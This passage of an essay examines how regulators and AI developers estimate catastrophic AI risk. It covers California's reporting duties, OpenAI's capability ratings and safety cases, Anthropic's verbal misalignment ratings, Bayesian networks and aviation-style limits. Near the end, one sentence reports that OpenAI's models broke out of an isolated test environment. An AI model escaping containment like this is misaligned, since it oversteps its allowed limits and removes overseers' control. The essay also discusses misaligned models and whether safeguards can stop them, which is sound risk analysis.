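The words "single incident" exclude large losses that are spread over many incidents. If the 128 successful ransomware attacks a year in SaferAI's baseline became 10,000, they would do about $8 billion of damage, but no single attack would come near $1 billion. The word "foreseeable" also seems to exclude any scenario that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, which would put much of the residual category outside the law.

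Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. They must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model, and report to the state on risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The law doesn't require a probability in any of these documents, or define how probable a risk must be to count as "material".

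### What companies publish

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic risks with the same process. The company's published ratings describe what a model can do. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This capability is important evidence about how likely an attack is to succeed, but to estimate the risk, an analyst would still need to know how many attackers there are, how often they try and how much damage they do.

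OpenAI is also starting to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" but says it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

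OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases, along with reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. It had also built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Engineers can test how fast this one barrier works, but that test doesn't measure how often 35 seconds would be too long.

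Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk come closer to likelihoods, but they are still words, without a range of frequencies.

In January 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* compared the cyber thresholds of leading developers and found that they generally lacked explicit probabilities, though a few contained other numbers. Magic, a smaller AI developer, set one threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks. Meta's thresholds mentioned software flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. An early OpenAI framework proposed a threshold at a doubling of attackers' productivity, but the company later removed it.

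No developer appears to have published a probability distribution over the frequency of an AI catastrophe. Such a distribution would need a list of scenarios, and many developers don't have one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

Another problem is that many companies compare a new model with already available AI instead of with a world without AI. Suppose each new model makes attacks 20% more frequent than the one before. After five models, attacks are about 2.5 times as frequent as at the start, even if the company considered each 20% rise too small to matter.

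### Other ways to decide what is safe enough

**Numerical limits.** Aviation regulators accept a failure that would destroy an airliner only if it is expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. European certification guidance takes a target for all such failures combined, one accident in ten million flight hours, and divides it among an assumed hundred possible failures to get this figure. Even aviation's limit therefore depends on a rough guess at the number of scenarios.

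Aviation can tolerate that guess because engineers understand aircraft well and a long accident record would reveal a serious mistake. An AI regulator could copy the arithmetic but wouldn't know how many scenarios to divide the total by. It also couldn't check whether a company had met such a low limit.

**Bayesian networks.** *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes setting limits on probabilities calculated with a Bayesian network. For each quantity in the network, the analyst fills in a table that gives its probability for every combination of the things that directly affect it. The paper's case study is phishing. In this much simpler, invented version, the question is whether a year's phishing losses will pass a level that society considers intolerable:

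| AI writes expert-quality messages | Email filters work | Chance of intolerable losses |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 2% |
| No | No | 10% |
| Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Yes | No | 50% |

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model can write such messages and, independently, an 80% chance that the filters work. The chance of intolerable losses is then 7.9%. If a test shows that the model can write them, the chance rises to 18%, and a company that has promised to hold back any model above 15% must hold this one back. If a further test shows that the filters work against the model's messages, the chance falls to 10% and the company can release it.

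This is better than a pass or fail, because the same test result can lead to different decisions depending on the defences. The main weakness is that the network needs many numbers. Two yes-or-no causes require a table with four rows, but ten require 1,024. For new kinds of attack, experts would have to supply most of the probabilities. The network also leaves out any cause nobody thought of.

**Safety cases.** A safety case can combine test results, monitoring and limits on access without turning them into one number. However, it isn't meant to cover every scenario or estimate likelihoods, so *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends using the results of risk models as evidence within it. Its main weakness is that it can reduce the question of whether any scenarios are missing to a single premise. If that premise is false, as "threat modeling is sufficient" in Anthropic's risk report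 might be, good evidence for the other premises may not help.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* examines nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, which all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for other risks. For example, European aviation rules require that no single failure, however improbable, can destroy an airliner.

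Gasiola and colleagues read the EU's AI law as doing something similar. On their reading, it puts severity first and bans some uses of AI regardless of the probability of harm. For example, it bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions. A regulator who assesses severity first can reserve the difficult work of estimating probabilities for the most severe harms.

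The main weakness is that nobody can yet firmly guarantee how an advanced AI model will behave. Unlike an aircraft, which engineers design part by part, an AI model comes from training, and its developers only partly understand its inner workings. For now, guarantees have to come from the model's surroundings, for example from keeping it disconnected from dangerous equipment. Even those guarantees can fail, as they did when OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment. Someone also still has to list the intolerable events.

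### Does a number claim too much?

Critics of quantified risk say that numbers make guesses look authoritative. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* favours using numbers but warns of "quantitative bias", the tendency to give a figure too much weight because it looks exact. For example, the 6.4% chance of success in SaferAI's ransomware baseline looks like a measurement but is the product of nine rough estimates.

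Participants in the 2026 workshop feared that complex models built on poor data would give a false sense of accuracy. Adding detail also adds possible links between inputs. A model with ten uncertain inputs has 45 pairs that might be linked, but most current models treat every input as independent.

Defenders of numbers reply that verbal ratings hide the same guesses. Company thresholds rely on words such as "meaningful" and "significant", and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that what counts as meaningful can shift as models improve. Two readers could interpret the verbal likelihoods in Anthropic's August risk report very differently:

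| | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Severe misalignment: "very unlikely" | 1% | 10% |
| Safeguards prevent a catastrophe from it: "somewhat likely" | 80% | 55% |
| Chance of misalignment that safeguards don't stop | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The second reader's result is more than 20 times the first's, even though both could agree with everything in the report. If Anthropic had published its own numbers, even rough ones, the readers could at least have argued about them.

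The defenders seem right that a company still has to guess when it uses words instead of numbers. Numerical estimates can also be very imprecise, and a range like "between 0.2% and 4.5%" shows the uncertainty more clearly than "low" does. The UK's National Risk Register takes a middle course by sorting threats, from pandemics to cyberattacks, into bands of likelihood and impact.

But a range can also mislead if it is too narrow, as the Lewis group judged WASH-1400's to be. Even when the range is wide, readers may take the total for the listed scenarios as the total risk. Reporting the residual category separately helps prevent this, even if the analyst can say only that nobody knows its size.
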